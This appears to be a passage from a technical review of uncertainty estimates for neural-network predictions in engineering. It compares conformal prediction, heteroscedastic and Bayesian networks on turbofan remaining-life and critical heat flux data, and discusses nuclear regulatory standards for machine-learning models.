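Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all conditions. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data whose noise standard deviation rises steadily from 0.1 at one end of the range to 1.0 in the middle, then falls back to 0.1. Basic conformal prediction gave intervals that were too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. If the noise is Gaussian, intervals with a constant half-width of 1.3 cover 95% of outcomes on average, but only 81% in the middle.

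The errors of remaining-life predictions also vary with the stage of life. In Sharma's best run on FD001, the root mean square error was 5.1 flights for engines with at most 30 flights left, 12.9 for those with 30 to 80, and 19.0 for those with more than 80. If the three stages were equally common and the errors Gaussian, a constant interval that contained 95% of all outcomes would be ± 29 flights. It would contain only 87% of outcomes for engines with more than 80 flights left. For an engine with 20 flights left, it would be almost three times as wide as necessary and too wide to be useful for scheduling its removal.

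The usual remedy is to divide each error by a predicted spread σ(x) before sorting. The interval for a new input is the prediction ± qσ(x), where q is the ratio at the required position in the sorted list. In Wu and colleagues' example, this worked well when boosted decision trees predicted both the mean and the spread, but less well with neural networks. A deep ensemble did about as well without conformal correction. MC dropout gave intervals of almost the same width everywhere. A Bayesian network's intervals adapted only slightly to the input, though that network was much smaller than the others.

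Cazzola and colleagues tested both forms on critical heat flux, with 300 calibration measurements and a target of 95%.

| Method | Average half-width | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Conformal, spread from a second network | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Heteroscedastic network | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Bayesian heteroscedastic network | 17.5% | 95.6% |

They attribute the 93.1% to the interval's constant width, which cannot adapt. But the guarantee does not require an adaptive width, and with 300 calibration measurements a shortfall of this size could easily be chance. The constant width is a bigger problem within particular ranges of heat flux. The interval's half-width was 302 kilowatts per square metre. If errors have a standard deviation of 10% of the heat flux, that interval contains practically every outcome at a heat flux of 500 but only 45% at 5,000.

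Calibrating each regime separately would restore the guarantee within each one. With thousands of heat flux measurements this is easy, but for engines it would take at least 19 run-to-failure records for every regime.

Intervals can also adapt well without conformal correction. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) uses a Gaussian process whose intervals narrow as a compressor nears the end of its life. Its 95% intervals covered 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of test windows in three scenarios. These figures are again averages over windows that share a compressor's history, so they do not show whether the narrow intervals near failure are reliable.

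### Whether the weight posterior is still needed

A conformal correction can guarantee average coverage on familiar equipment for any network, so a distribution over the weights is unnecessary for that purpose. A fixed network with this correction needs no prior or approximate posterior, and it takes a single pass per prediction.

Cazzola and colleagues object that a correction applied after training leaves the network's internal features unchanged. They prefer networks that learn their uncertainty along with the prediction, and argue that these detect the transition between the two kinds of boiling crisis. Their results support varying the interval width with the input, but not necessarily learning that width together with the prediction, because the conformal version with a second network also gave its widest intervals in the transition, where their relative width exceeded 100%.

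The Bayesian network's intervals were narrower than the conformal ones, and the difference in coverage explains only a small part of this. The weight posterior can hardly explain the rest, because epistemic variance was just 6% of the network's total variance.

Cazzola and colleagues also trained networks to output a lower and an upper limit directly, with a penalty when coverage fell below 95%. The basic version reached 96.0% coverage, but in another version the upper limit was below the network's prediction for 598 measurements, or 2.6% of the data.

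The strongest argument for using a weight posterior concerns inputs without calibration data, where the multiplier q is fixed and only σ(x) can widen the interval. A second network trained on familiar errors will not necessarily predict a larger spread for an unfamiliar engine, but epistemic variance should grow. The engineer can therefore use the Bayesian standard deviation as σ(x). If q is 2.5, a standard deviation of 4 flights gives ± 10 flights, and one of 12 gives ± 30. The guarantee still holds for exchangeable data, but for other data the interval is only as reliable as the posterior approximation. Testing on a held-out gap can show whether the posterior's spread widens more usefully than that of a second network or an ensemble. If it does not, the posterior adds computation without making the interval safer.

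### Official requirements and evidence from service

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts safety analyses that combine a physical model's best estimate with its uncertainty, according to Wu and colleagues, who include Joshua Kaizer of the commission. Nuclear analysts have developed procedures for this since the late 1980s. But Wu and colleagues found that most earlier nuclear studies that used neural networks as surrogates for physical models left the networks' own error out of the total uncertainty.

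Requirements for the networks themselves are less developed. Wu and colleagues report that very few quantitative measures exist for verifying and validating machine learning models. The VVUQ 70 subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers aims to develop standards for assessing the credibility of machine learning in mechanistic and process modelling, but as Wu and colleagues describe this work, it sets no required coverage and prescribes no test. They also say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is considering most of the quality issues they discuss, which include whether others can reproduce a model and whether it applies to unseen conditions.

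The first phase of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's critical heat flux benchmark received 47 submissions from 30 institutions, and uncertainty is to be a major task in the second. Wu and colleagues propose that intervals should reach the stated coverage, be no wider than that coverage requires, and widen under extrapolation. A test on randomly chosen records checks only the first two of these criteria.

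In *Verification of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Yang, Chen and Patelli (2025) devised their own test problem for a Bayesian network that includes physical laws. They then used the network to predict, from a very small dataset, when a steel alloy fractures.

Little of the evidence for Bayesian networks comes from equipment in service. The turbofans were simulated, and the battery, creep and critical heat flux data came from laboratories. SAFARI-1 is an operating reactor, but its measurements concern neutron flux, not failure. The deep ensemble gave the narrowest intervals for its fuel assemblies, MC dropout gave the widest, and the Bayesian network's fell in between. All three methods followed the measurements closely, but Wu and colleagues give no coverage figures, so the reader cannot tell which width was right. None of these studies followed a fleet whose operator used the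 intervals to decide when to remove parts, so they provide no direct evidence that such intervals prevent failures.
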